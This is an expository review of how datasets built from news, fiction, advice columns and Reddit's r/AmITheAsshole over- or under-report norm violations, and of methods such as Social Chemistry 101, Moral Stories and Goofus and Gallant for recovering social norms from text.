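This work makes it likely that crime news increases worry, but it doesn't settle how far the news distorts people's estimates of how common crime is. Readers can check the news against what they hear from neighbours and friends, and sometimes against statistics, but a program that learns only from articles can't. Because people misjudge how common violations are, whatever the cause, someone who needs an independent count can ask people what they have done or what has happened to them, but shouldn't ask them to estimate how common violations are.

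### Errors in the measurement

When there are more mentions than events, as with the 7,300 mentions per plane crash, some events have been counted more than once. Counting only the events that got any mention avoids this. In *Assessing the Gun Violence Archive and Public Police Data as Comprehensive Sources*, Anchan, Harris and colleagues (2025) did this for 766 people whom a Boston hospital treated for gunshot wounds between 2019 and 2023. They looked for each patient in the Gun Violence Archive, an American database that relies heavily on news reports. The archive included 95 of the 96 patients who died (99%) and 468 of the 670 who survived (70%), so a fatal injury was only 1.4 times as likely to be included as a nonfatal one.

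The amount of coverage varies far more. Bagley and colleagues matched 35,991 articles to individual incidents and estimated that a mass shooting gets about ten articles in a mostly white neighbourhood and about four in a neighbourhood where most residents are people of colour, even when the incidents are otherwise alike. Counting articles would make equally frequent shootings look two and a half times as common in the mostly white neighbourhoods. Duplication distorts counts in a similar way, because song lyrics recur across the web and some news articles have several addresses.

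Another common error comes from phrases with more than one meaning, which can be found by reading a sample of the matches. Acisu (2025), in the methods document for the Our World in Data article, explains that the search for "stroke" had to exclude articles about golf. The search also had to exclude passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. Requiring a keyword to appear more than once often cut the number of articles by half or more. The homicide search has no exclusion for sport, so a basketball report that used the word "shooting" twice would seem to qualify. It also picks up non-fatal assaults and domestic violence, although the official figure used for comparison includes only killings. The multiple of 43 is therefore probably too high.

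Programs may also treat fiction as fact. Knext extracted the claim that lies may be true from text about the film *True Lies*. Some of the 603,933 mentions of plane crashes must come from the plots of films and novels, whose authors choose events for their own reasons. A researcher can measure the effect by repeating the count on a corpus without fiction and checking how much the ratio changes.

A wrong denominator is easy to miss because the division still produces a plausible number. The count of 83 plane crashes looks low for a country with so many private planes, and may cover only commercial flights. If it left out a thousand crashes of small planes, the true ratio would be about 560 mentions per crash instead of 7,300. The terrorism multiple has a similar weakness because it divides by deaths in the US, but the coverage includes articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas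 attacked Israel that year.

These multiples are also unstable when a cause kills few people. An earlier comparison by Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, found that homicide was over-represented about 31 times and terrorism 3,900 times (Nieman Lab, 2019). His homicide figure is fairly close to the later 43, but his terrorism figure is less than a quarter of the later one. The 2023 terrorism multiple was based on only 16 deaths, so one more attack that killed 50 people would have cut it by about three quarters if coverage had stayed the same.

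Official statistics are selective as well. According to Lopez and Graham, victims and witnesses typically report fewer than seven in ten violent crimes other than homicide to the police, and the proportion changes from year to year. If people in Arkansas report non-violent crimes half as often as violent ones, violent crime is a smaller share of all crime than it is in the official records, and the front pages over-report it by twice as much as calculated earlier. In Boston, public police data covered 97% of the patients shot inside the city but only 46 of the 108 shot elsewhere. Checking official figures against victim surveys or hospital records can reveal such gaps.

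The share of officially recorded events that the news reports also varies by place and time. *Making the news* (2020) found that news reports covered 46% of the shooting victims in 2017 police data for Philadelphia and 65% of those for Rochester, New York. *Assessing the Gun Violence Archive as an Epidemiologic Data Source* (Gobaud, Mehranbod and colleagues, 2023) found that the archive contained 49% of Philadelphia's police-recorded shootings in 2017 and 93% in 2018. If the city had had the same number of shootings in both years, the archive's count would still have nearly doubled.

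Two incomplete lists can be used to partly correct each other if they miss different events. The archive contained 563 of the Boston patients and the police data 685, with 512 in both, so the archive had 75% of the patients known to the police. If it also had 75% of all patients, there would be about 753 patients, close to the true 766. But the two lists together contained 736 people, so this method implies that 17 were missing from both, when the real number was 30. Patients who made their own way to the hospital were less likely to be on either list than those who came by ambulance. When events are missing from both lists for the same reason, both lists look more complete than they are. This problem is harder to correct for unpaid wages, because reporters seldom cover them and many cases are never reported to the police.

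## Judging stories and forum posts as sources

Researchers can check news reports of shootings against hospital records, but no similar records exist for bad dinners, family quarrels or tactless remarks. Many everyday norms concern this kind of conduct, and people write about it mostly in stories and forum posts. Without an outside count, anyone who uses these sources has to work out why someone wrote each account and how it reached the corpus.

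### Why a story needs a departure from the expected

The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991) that a story worth telling must be about a departure from a script, such as the usual way to behave in a restaurant. Listeners need the script as background, but reciting it doesn't make a story.

Bruner's observation that "a breach presupposes a norm" supports the case for learning norms from violations. But events can depart from the script without anyone behaving badly, as when a broken oven disrupts a dinner. A program that hasn't yet learned the norms can distinguish such mishaps from violations only by how the people in the story react.

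Bruner also observed that breaches follow conventions. Storytellers keep returning to familiar troubles, such as the betrayed wife and the swindled innocent, and audiences judge these stories by whether they seem lifelike. A collection of novels may contain many betrayals because readers enjoy that plot. If betrayals become more common in novels, the cause may be literary fashion rather than a change in how spouses behave.

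The linguist William Labov reached a related view by studying stories that ordinary people told about their own lives, mostly in interviews. A story takes longer to tell than a normal turn in conversation, so the speaker needs an event that justifies the extra time. Labov calls such an event reportable. Death, sex and moral indignation are almost always reportable, while other subjects depend heavily on the audience. He defines a story's most reportable event as the one that is least common and matters most to the people in the story. In any collection of such stories, therefore, narrators chose the central events partly because they were uncommon.

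Ordinary conduct does appear in these stories, mostly near the beginning. Labov proposes that narrators work backwards from the most reportable event, asking how each thing came about, until they reach something that people like them usually do. In one of his examples, Harold Shambaugh recalls drinking with his shipmates in a bar in Buenos Aires when a Norwegian sailor accused him of sitting with the Norwegian's woman. Shambaugh shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing he knew, he was on the floor and someone was telling him that his throat was cut. Shambaugh never explains why he and his shipmates were drinking in a bar, because listeners already know that sailors in port do this. The opening of a story is therefore probably a better guide to descriptive norms than its climax, although it still omits whatever didn't lead to the trouble.

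The narrator also decides who appears to have broken a norm. Shambaugh treats the Norwegian's complaint as nonsense. Labov thinks a woman who had arrived with the Norwegian may really have been at the table. If so, the Norwegian had a grievance and would have started the story earlier. Some narrators go further and present their opponents as breaking every norm and themselves as keeping them all. If a corpus contains only one side's account, a learner may identify the right norm but blame the wrong person.

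### Learning a normal dinner from terrible ones

Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to predict script events from domain-specific text*, tried to teach a program the restaurant script from "Dinners from Hell", a blog where readers submit accounts of awful meals. They collected 237 stories and removed 94 that were off topic, such as letters to the webmaster and stories about dinners that were not in restaurants. The remaining 143 stories averaged 352 words.

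In one story, a family of about eight orders three large pizzas for a birthday. The pizzas don't come. A waitress goes to check and never returns, and then a second waitress does the same. After more than an hour, the father asks for the manager, who explains that the pizzas got stuck in the oven and burned. The manager brings six medium pizzas for the price of three large and takes half off the bill.

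This account still includes much of the normal script. The family chooses a restaurant, orders, waits for the food, eats and gets a bill. The story also contains evidence of what the family thought should have happened. Labov argues that narrators use negatives and words such as "would" to compare events with an alternative that didn't occur. Here the writer complains that the waitress "did not come back" and that it would have been nice if someone had told them about the problem. Both remarks show that the writer expected staff to keep waiting customers informed.

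The program could not interpret such remarks. It looked for events that share a participant, such as a group ordering and then waiting, and learned which events tend to occur together in the same story. To test the program, Rudinger and colleagues hid one event from a story it had not been trained on and had it rank all the events it had learned by how well they filled the gap. They repeated this test 2,273 times.

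Four students labelled the 8,202 verbs in the corpus of restaurant stories, with three students judging each verb, and classed only 30.7% as related to eating out. "Ordered a steak" was related, for example, and "answered the phone" was not. The researchers tested the program by hiding only related events, so its score did not depend on predicting unrelated ones. They still trained it on all the verbs, without using the labels.

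The results were modest. Out of about 1,480 kinds of event in the corpus, the best version of the program ranked the hidden one 272nd on average, compared with 298th for a simple method that always ranked the most frequent events first. The program also scored higher on a measure that gives extra credit for placing the right answer near the top (0.089 compared with 0.062). But it ranked the hidden event in its top 50 only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple method.

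Even a perfect score would not show that a program had learned what a normal dinner is like. The label "related to eating in a restaurant" covers abnormal events as well as normal ones. Sending for the manager plausibly qualifies, and the hidden events and the training stories both came from accounts of terrible dinners. A program could therefore score well while predicting that most diners end up speaking to the manager. Rudinger and colleagues noted that the stories contain many violations of the script and left open whether these affect what the program learns.

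Mishaps in the stories may be less of a problem than they seem. If each dinner goes wrong in its own way, ordering will recur across the corpus while a burnt pizza will appear only once. The best version of the program therefore ranked any event it had seen in fewer than five stories below the rest. But this doesn't help with problems that recur. Slow service, complaints and refunds probably appear in many of the stories, so frequency alone can't distinguish them from ordering and paying. To find out whether the program had mistaken them for normal events, someone would have to test it on accounts of uneventful dinners.

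### How a quarrel gets into a dataset

The blog usually gives only the diner's opinion of what happened. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe their part in a conflict and ask others whether they were in the wrong. Nautilus reports that the forum has 24 million members and that its moderators call it "a catharsis for the frustrated moral philosopher in all of us". Users reply with a short code to indicate who is at fault (the author, the other person, everyone or nobody) or to ask for more information.

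In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built a dataset of 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments from the forum, covering November 2018 to April 2019. They chose the forum because they expected reporting bias to make fiction and non-fiction misrepresent the situations people encounter. The forum has the advantage that ordinary people write about their own lives without an editor choosing the subject. But an incident still has to get through several filters, as one of the anecdotes illustrates.

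In one forum post, a householder describes saying "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesman before he could speak, then closing the door. People presumably turn salespeople away every day without writing about it, but this householder wrote because a friend thought it was rude. Most such incidents never reach the forum, because nobody objects and the person who acted has no doubts. People who know they have done something dreadful also have little reason to ask strangers about it.

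Next, other users have to respond. This post received seven verdicts, all in the householder's favour. The median in *Scruples* was eight, but the mean was about 19 because a few posts attract an enormous number. Adding up verdicts across the forum therefore gives those posts most of the weight. Suppose nine posts get eight verdicts each, all clearing the author, and a tenth gets 800, all condemning the author. About 92% of the verdicts would be condemnations, although commenters condemned only one author in ten.

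Finally, researchers decide which posts to keep. Lourie and colleagues removed posts that were too short, deleted by users or written by moderators, among others. When they checked a sample of 625 posts by hand, 56% were of a kind they wanted to exclude. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues narrowed 509,230 posts to 369,161, partly by requiring at least five comments on each. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 2,939 posts from early 2025 that excludes anything under 1,000 characters. That rule would have removed the story of the salesman, which is about 700 characters long. A minimum length makes sense for giving a language model enough detail to judge, but it probably removes simple cases more often than complicated ones.

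The labels can also change the meaning of a verdict. *Scruples* records the seven "not the asshole" verdicts as judgments that the other person was in the wrong, which would mean that seven people blamed the salesman for knocking. Yudkin and colleagues treat the same code as clearing the author. Some of the seven may have meant only that closing the door was fine, so it would be risky to infer a norm against door-to-door selling from their answers.

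### What people post about and what commenters condemn

In the development set of Lourie and colleagues' *Scruples*, 54.4% of judgments blamed only the other person, 29.8% blamed only the post's author, 4.8% blamed everyone, 8.9% blamed nobody and 2.1% asked for more information. About 35% therefore blamed the author, alone or with others. Yudkin and colleagues studied posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and found that, on average, 31% of a post's verdicts were condemning, after giving more weight to comments that other users had endorsed.

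Both figures describe how a forum responded to people who told their own stories and wondered whether they had done wrong, so neither measures how often people break norms. Commenters usually side with the author, perhaps because people worry too much, post when they expect support, or tell the story in their own favour. The verdicts can't show how much each of these contributes.

The subjects are mostly domestic. Lourie and colleagues found that family and romantic relationships dominated, with some disputes from shops and workplaces. Yudkin and colleagues found that the most common settings were family (21% of posts), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). They also trained a language model on hand-labelled posts and used it to sort all the posts into 29 types of dilemma. The table shows five of them. A post can belong to more than one type, and the last column covers only posts whose author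 did the thing in question.

| What the person may have done | Share of posts | Average share of condemning verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Did something that someone close to them disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Failed to do something that someone close to them expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Had an inappropriate or excessive private feeling | 12.7% | 28.1% |
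| Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Failing to do what someone expects got the mildest verdicts of all 29 types. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that people may worry too much about refusing requests. But a refusal is most likely to reach the forum when someone has made a fuss about it, and refusals of unreasonable requests may cause the most noticeable fuss. If so, commenters would judge the refusals they see leniently even if they thought most refusals were selfish.

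### Too much conflict and too many doubtful cases

A comparison with a survey suggests that the forum over-represents open disputes. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. They most often described accidental harm. The most common type of experience on the forum was doing something that another person disapproves of, which by definition involves someone who objects. People can worry about a careless remark in private, but an objection gives them a dispute to ask strangers about.

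Otherwise the two sources were fairly similar. The correlation between how common each of the 29 types was on the forum and in the survey was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that forum posts resemble the dilemmas that trouble Americans generally. It is weak evidence of how often such dilemmas occur, because the survey also covered only occasions that had troubled people. For example, someone who kept a hundred promises and worried about one would describe only the one that worried them.

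The forum also over-represents doubtful cases, which make a group look more divided than it is, as the odds formula showed. An average condemnation rate of 31% doesn't measure how divided commenters were, since it could come from a 31–69 split on every post or from unanimous condemnation of 31% of posts. *Scruples* provides better evidence of division. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even an ideal predictor, given the exact split of the community's opinion on each anecdote, would score only about 0.71 out of 1 at naming the most common verdict. This is partly because opinion on many anecdotes is split and partly because a handful of votes may not reflect the wider split.

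People post about conduct they are unsure of, which also distorts comparisons between kinds of conduct. Commenters condemned cheating in 45.3% of verdicts, deliberate deception in 43.2%, and intentional harm in 39.2%. These figures don't establish that people consider dishonesty worse than cruelty, because Yudkin and colleagues caution that the forum probably excludes the worst harms, which nobody is uncertain about. If nine in ten intentional harms were plainly wrong and people posted only about the tenth, the 39.2% would cover only the harms that were easiest to defend.

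Doubtful cases are still useful for learning which details affect people's judgments. Commenters judged intentional harm more harshly than accidental harm, and lying more harshly than withholding information (43.2% compared with 35.1%). Both patterns match earlier experiments. Clear cases would reveal less about these distinctions, since nearly everyone would give the same verdict whatever the details.

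### Whose verdicts they are

The people who post and comment are not a random sample of any society. Yudkin and colleagues report that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and they studied only English-language posts. To test how widely the verdicts apply, they had 1,227 other people, mostly in online studies, judge 5,090 of the posts. These readers' verdicts correlated with the forum's at 0.59. Each post had only three or four readers, so chance would have lowered this figure, and the real agreement is probably closer. In the survey of 510 Americans, where a separate group judged the dilemmas, the correlation was 0.68 across types of dilemma. Both results support using the forum as a rough guide to what Americans condemn, but neither shows that its verdicts apply in other countries.

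One forum user can judge hundreds of posts, so a prolific minority can make its opinion look like the group's. A total such as the 626,714 judgments in *Scruples* doesn't show how many people supplied them or whether the most active were harsher than the rest. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) reduces this risk by including only commenters with at most 100 comments. The resulting sample contains 126,716 comments by 18,111 people, or about seven each. The study also requires that people's age and gender be known, which makes the sample selective in another way, since many users presumably never mention them.

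Readers of the forum see the verdicts but not how many people wrote them. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes a "majority illusion", in which people think an opinion is more common than it is, often because highly visible users hold it. Someone who reads hundreds of harsh verdicts from the same few accounts could easily make this mistake.

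In an experiment reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that vote shares can also change readers' own judgments. They gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from a set of 135 forum posts. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence before and after seeing what share of the forum's users agreed with them. In 15.9% of cases they changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that did not see the shares. This was more likely when more users disagreed with them. Among participants who had not already given the highest confidence rating, 25.9% became more confident after seeing the shares, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

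Participants saw only percentages, without any arguments. If those percentages come from an unrepresentative group, readers may shift their views towards a majority that exists only on the forum. But most participants did not change their answers, and the researchers deliberately included many divisive posts, on which people may be easier to sway. The experiment also measured what people judged to be right, not how common they thought an opinion was.

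People may read earlier verdicts before giving their own, so later verdicts may not be independent. Goglia and colleagues compared verdicts in over 6,000 discussions before and after the forum displayed the most popular verdict. Afterwards, people gave fewer verdicts and used more persuasive language. They still tended to agree with the majority on whether the author was at fault, but moved away from its exact verdict. They might, for example, say that nobody was at fault instead of blaming the other person. Goglia and colleagues see this as resistance to the majority, though a change in who was commenting could produce a similar pattern. Either way, researchers who want independent opinions should analyse early and late verdicts separately.

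### Choosing between sources

Confessions and advice columns differ from the forum in who decides what counts as a problem. People who confess have usually accepted some blame, so confessions probably contain more secret and clear-cut violations and fewer disputes about who was right. People who write to an advice column may be just as unsure as the forum's users, but an editor or columnist chooses which letters to print. A single columnist then replies, so readers don't learn how a community divides.

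Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) made a limited comparison between sources in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* They took 400 norms from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of one-sentence norms written by annotators, with 100 from each of four sources: r/AmITheAsshole, the forum r/confessions, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories about everyday life. Fifty Americans and 11 language models from 2024 or earlier estimated how many people would agree with each norm. When the instructions set out the possible answers in a table, nine of the models differed most from the human estimates on the Dear Abby norms. The gaps between sources were mostly small and their cause is unclear, but a model that judges agreement well for norms from one source may do worse on another.

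The table compares the conclusions each source can support when the researcher has no independent count of how often people follow the norm. The entries for fiction, confessions and advice columns are based mainly on how people choose what to write or print, because these sources lack counts like those for news.

| Source | What it over-reports | What it omits | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|---|
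| News | Violent, surprising or very harmful violations | Compliance, and wrongs that officials and reporters seldom pursue, such as unpaid wages | That a particular event happened, and which wrongs get public attention |
| Fiction | Breaches that suit familiar plots | Routine acts that don't advance the plot | Which acts an audience will recognize as a breach |
| Personal accounts, including confessions | The narrator's most unusual or upsetting experiences, from one side | Uneventful occasions and the other side's case | What the narrator expected, and some of the ordinary conduct that came before the trouble |
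| Forums that judge conduct | Open disputes and doubtful cases, especially within families | Conduct that nobody questions, and acts that are plainly terrible | Which details affect the judgment of the people who comment there |
| Advice columns | Problems that a columnist or editor finds worth printing | Problems that people solve themselves, and disagreement among readers | What a columnist considers acceptable advice for that readership |

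## Recovering the rule from reports of its violation

All of these sources over-report some kind of trouble, but an account of trouble often reveals what the writer expected instead. Readers can infer from the "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses usually break, even though the sentence describes one that didn't. A researcher who collects such expectations instead of counting events doesn't need to know how often people write about glasses. The argument that blame reveals rules depends on the same idea.

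### Sentences that give away an expectation

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without stating it. Linguists commonly test for one by checking whether it survives when the sentence becomes a denial or a question. "He forgot to tip the waiter", "He didn't forget to tip the waiter" and "Did he forget to tip the waiter?" all presuppose that he meant to tip or was supposed to. All three are therefore evidence of a tipping rule, although only the first reports a violation.

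*Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that searches for sentences that imply general rules. People rarely state that a car crash may injure the driver, but they imply it when they write "Sally crashed her car into a tree, but she wasn't hurt". The program analyses the grammar of each sentence and looks for one of eight patterns that the researchers wrote by hand. It then removes details such as names and rewrites the sentence as a general rule. When "but" or "yet" signals that an expectation failed, the program reverses the second half by adding or removing "not".

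| Pattern | Sentence | Rule, slightly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| "But" after an expectation that failed | A ship "ran out her big guns, but did not fire a shot" | A ship that runs out its guns may fire a shot |
| "But" between something good and something bad | "He is very clever but eccentric" | A very clever man may be eccentric |
| "Expecting to" | "He stood before her in the doorway, evidently expecting to be invited in" | A man who stands before a woman in a doorway may expect an invitation to come in |
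| "Hoping to" | "Elisabeth smiled, hoping to lighten the conversational tone" | A woman who smiles may hope to lighten the tone |

The program doesn't reverse the sentence about the clever man, because that would produce the claim that clever men may not be eccentric. It identifies such cases by looking up both adjectives in a dictionary of positive and negative words.

Gordon and Schubert ran the program on personal stories from blogs. Two judges then rated whether each of 100 of its rules was a clear, plausible and useful general claim, from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.55. Both judges liked the rule that a person who texts a man may get a reply. A worse rule was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid some pointless conversations. It probably made sense only in the original story.

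The word "may" makes a good rating easier to get, since texting a man "may" get a reply even if only one man in twenty answers. Each rule also tends to come from a single sentence, because the same two clauses rarely appear together again. The ratings therefore suggest that many of the rules are plausible, but they do not suggest that the expectation behind each one is widely shared.

### From expectations to social rules

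Suppose someone writes, "She borrowed my car for a week but didn't refill the tank." Reversing the second half gives the rule that a person who borrows a car for a week may refill the tank. This is close to a familiar norm, and we can recover it from a single complaint without counting how many borrowers refill the tank.

The method can also get a norm backwards. It turns "He found a wallet full of cash, but he didn't keep it" into the rule that a man who finds a wallet full of cash may keep it. The writer evidently thought that many people would keep the money, and probably admired this man for not doing so. "But" marks what the writer expected, which can be the right thing to do or just the tempting thing. Such sentences are probably common, because people tend to write about compliance when it was in doubt.

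One of Gordon and Schubert's own examples, a central government that "knew this would happen but did not want to admit to it", is ambiguous in this way. If "but" marks a failed expectation, the sentence implies something like a norm, that governments normally admit what they know. If "but" contrasts something good with something bad, the program should keep the second half as it stands, and the rule is the more cynical one that a government may not want to admit a problem it knows about. Gordon and Schubert favour the second reading, but their program could not recognize contrasts between whole clauses. To recover the norm, a reader needs other evidence, such as an apology or the words "should have".

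The same approach can recover how often people expect something to happen. Gordon and Schubert's *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* gives the example "Bob hasn't slept in two days", which suggests that people normally sleep more often than that. Hardly anyone would write that Bob hasn't slept in two hours. The program counts such sentences and sorts activities into five categories, from "hourly" to "yearly". It also uses remarks about the last or next time someone did something, and phrases such as "every week". Those phrases can mislead, because writers often use them for extraordinary events, such as almost daily clashes between students and security forces.

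People exaggerate too, so the program uses the shorter interval unless the longer one is nearly as common in the text. Two judges gave 200 of its claims average ratings of 2.45 and 2.46 on a similar five-point scale. A simple alternative that labelled every activity "daily" got 3.06 and 3.51. The program was less reliable at identifying which activities are regular. Of 100 that it classed as irregular, the judges thought about 30 could reasonably count as regular.

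This comes close to inferring how often something ordinarily happens from remarks about exceptions. It should work well for sleep, which people can't skip for long, but social conduct is harder. "He hasn't called his mother in three weeks" suggests that the writer expects a call every week or two. But people would also write such sentences if most sons called once a month and felt guilty about it, and the program would then misclassify an injunctive norm as a descriptive one.

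### Asking annotators for the rule

Patterns detect an expectation only when the writer used the words they match. A person can often read an account without any such words and still say which rule it involves. Paid online workers did this for Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from 2020. They read a short description of a situation and wrote rules of thumb, each a sentence that combines a judgment, such as "it is okay", with an action. The situations came from r/AmITheAsshole and the three other sources that Galarnyk and colleagues compared. One situation reads, "Asking someone at the gym to stop talking to me."

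The dataset contains about 292,000 rules of thumb. Workers also labelled them on 12 dimensions, including whether the act is good or bad, how much social pressure surrounds it and whether it is legal. The labels and written descriptions total over 4.5 million. For one label, workers estimated how many people would agree with the rule, from under 1% to over 90%. This question is directly about approval, so the answer needn't depend on how often anyone breaks the rule or writes about it.

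The answers are unreliable, however. Galarnyk and colleagues point out that most rules had only one annotator. For the 400 rules in their comparison, which had 50 annotators each, they calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators may have had very different ideas of what other people think, or nearly all the rules may be so widely accepted that there was little to tell them apart. In either case, one annotator's estimate can't show that one rule has more support than another.

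The rules also hide disagreement. One annotator's rules can make a real dispute look settled, although r/AmITheAsshole itself makes people look more divided than they are. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) used about 30,000 of the situations from the forum and found that most had rules supporting only one side. The researchers produced the other side by replacing the judgment words with their opposites. This gave their model arguments for both verdicts, but the reversed rules aren't evidence that anyone holds the opposite view.

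The description of the gym contains no rule about talking to strangers, so the worker had to supply one. Annotation is valuable because people know a lot about ordinary conduct that no writer recorded. The rules are therefore evidence of what the workers think, and the forum posts served as prompts. About 94% of the workers lived in the United States and 89% identified as white.

### Pairing each violation with an act of compliance

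Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, used rules from Social Chemistry 101 to collect examples of people following and breaking norms. They had 130 workers write roughly 12,000 seven-sentence stories. The first three sentences give a norm, a situation and a character's goal. The other four describe an act that follows the norm, an act that breaks it, and a consequence of each. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on a leash for an hour or lets her run loose, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian.

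Both acts have to achieve the character's goal, so they should differ in whether they follow the norm. Someone writing about a real incident would probably mention only the loose dog.

Pairing each violation with one case of compliance also fixes their ratio, so the odds of violation in the text are always 1 and the odds formula gives k = (1 − v) / v. If 2% of people break a norm, the corpus over-represents violations by a factor of 49. If 70% break it, k is about 0.43, and the corpus under-represents violations. The text looks the same in both cases, so it contains no information about v. King and Zeng's correction for balanced samples requires the overall rate of violation, which nobody has for most of these norms.

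In one of the stories, Greg is running late for work, and the norm is that it is bad to pollute the environment with carbon emissions. He follows the norm if he cycles and breaks it if he drives his SUV. Emelin and colleagues define a norm as a rule "generally observed by most people", but driving is the usual way to get to work in the United States, so the act that the corpus labels immoral is probably the descriptive norm.

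Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to tell the two kinds of act apart. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored between 79% and 84% when given only the act, depending on how the researchers chose the test stories, and between 87% and 92% when given the norm as well. Adding the consequence raised the score to 99%, but workers had usually given good acts good outcomes and bad acts bad ones, so the model could succeed just by detecting whether the story ended happily. Such stories might mislead a learner into concluding that misconduct nearly always has visible bad consequences. In the Cologne experiment, most of the passengers said nothing about the litter.

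Writing the norm was harder than recognizing the violation. T5, another model from 2019, was given both acts and had to generate the rule that explained the difference. People judged 71% of its rules relevant, or 74% when it was also given the consequences. The standard for relevance was generous. In one story, Tom either politely asks his assistant Linda to fetch a page from the printer or calls her "hon" and orders her to run and get it. The worker's norm was about respecting women. One version of the model generated the rule that you shouldn't ask someone to get something for you, and Emelin and colleagues counted this as relevant even though Tom asks in both cases.

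Emelin and colleagues' models were also somewhat better at writing acts of compliance than violations. They succeeded in 69% of attempts to write an act that followed a given norm and 62% of attempts to write one that broke it. Emelin and colleagues suggest that most interactions in pretraining text follow the rules. If so, the text contains more compliance than one would guess from counting crime stories. But the reporting bias could still be large, for example, if compliance made up 60% of what people write about and 98% of what they do. It may also be harder to write an act that breaks a particular norm while achieving the character's goal.

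### Goofus and Gallant

The comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, published in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s, shows Gallant behaving properly and Goofus behaving badly in similar situations, so the character's name serves as a label. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns. They trained several models on half of the sentences. The best, a version of the language model BERT, correctly classified 90.8% of the rest.

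Twenty people scored only 81.8%, but they seem to have answered a different question, because Frazier and colleagues asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. A child who grabs the largest slice of cake behaves badly but surprises no one. Some of the apparent human errors may therefore reflect the difference between descriptive and injunctive norms.

To find out whether the model had learned anything beyond the comic, Frazier and colleagues tested it on plots from *Plotto*, a 1920s manual for fiction writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction. The table compares BERT's accuracy with the score for always giving the more common label, which can be calculated from their published precision and recall.

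| Test material | Always giving the more common label | BERT trained only on the comic | BERT with further training on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | not applicable |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% | 87.4% |

Without further training, BERT was barely more accurate than a program that ignores the text, but some of what it had learned did transfer. It scored 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on science fiction, on a measure where constant guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Another model, XLNet, reached 73.1% accuracy on science fiction. But the test covered mostly clear cases, because the researchers had removed items on which people disagreed, leaving 555 of 900 plots and 445 of 800 science fiction events.

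Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, reported 94% accuracy on the same 1,387 sentences with a larger training set. A program that only detects positive or negative sentiment scored 62%, so the task requires more than sentiment detection. But on the 819 panels from 2001 onwards, the best text-only model scored 72.9%. It had about a fifth fewer training examples, which seems too few to explain the whole drop. The older strips may have been easier to classify.

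The researchers also asked annotators which of 27 principles each act followed or broke. Agreement was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because one act can involve several principles. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o choose two principles for each act. When reviewers checked 100 acts, they accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases. But accepting a suggestion is easier than picking the same principle as someone else from a list of 27, so this result doesn't show that people agreed more than before.

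Al Nahian and colleagues prefer the comic to datasets built from Reddit because its creators meant to teach good behaviour. The comic avoids Reddit's selection of disputes but has a selection bias of its own, since the magazine presumably chooses lessons that children need. Rules that no child breaks, and rules that apply only to adults, are unlikely to appear. A single label can also hide a second norm. In one panel, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera, and apologizes. The sentence gets one label, although breaking the camera was bad and admitting it was good.

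### Training a model to name the norm

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with written norms from existing collections about different cultures, rather than with stories or forum posts, and uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate scenes around them. In some scenes a person follows the norm, in others a person breaks it, and in others nobody has acted yet. For example, a host in Iran offers more food to a guest who has not yet replied. The norm is to decline politely at first and then accept.

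The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, to read a scene and state the norm. The training set has 1,290 scenes based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, including 610 violations and 340 acts of compliance. The researchers again chose this ratio, so it isn't evidence of how often people follow or break norms in real life. When a scene includes a completed act, the instructions warn that "the described behavior is not itself evidence of the local convention", which discourages the model from treating whatever someone did as the custom.

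Another language model scored how well the results matched the original norms, from 0 to 1. On norms held back from training, the trained model scored 0.828. The same model without this training scored 0.660, or 0.763 when given three worked examples. The advantage only partly carried over to *Moral Stories*, where the trained model scored 0.831 and the untrained one scored 0.852 with three examples.

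Zhang and colleagues also gave the generated norms to a second model that answered users' questions. Human annotators checked 50 questions and found that 73% of its answers reflected the relevant norm, compared with 51% when it answered without the generated norms. Norms from the untrained model, given three examples, produced 75%, and the two-point difference could easily be chance. Providing the norm clearly helped in this check, but the special training did not show an advantage over a few examples.

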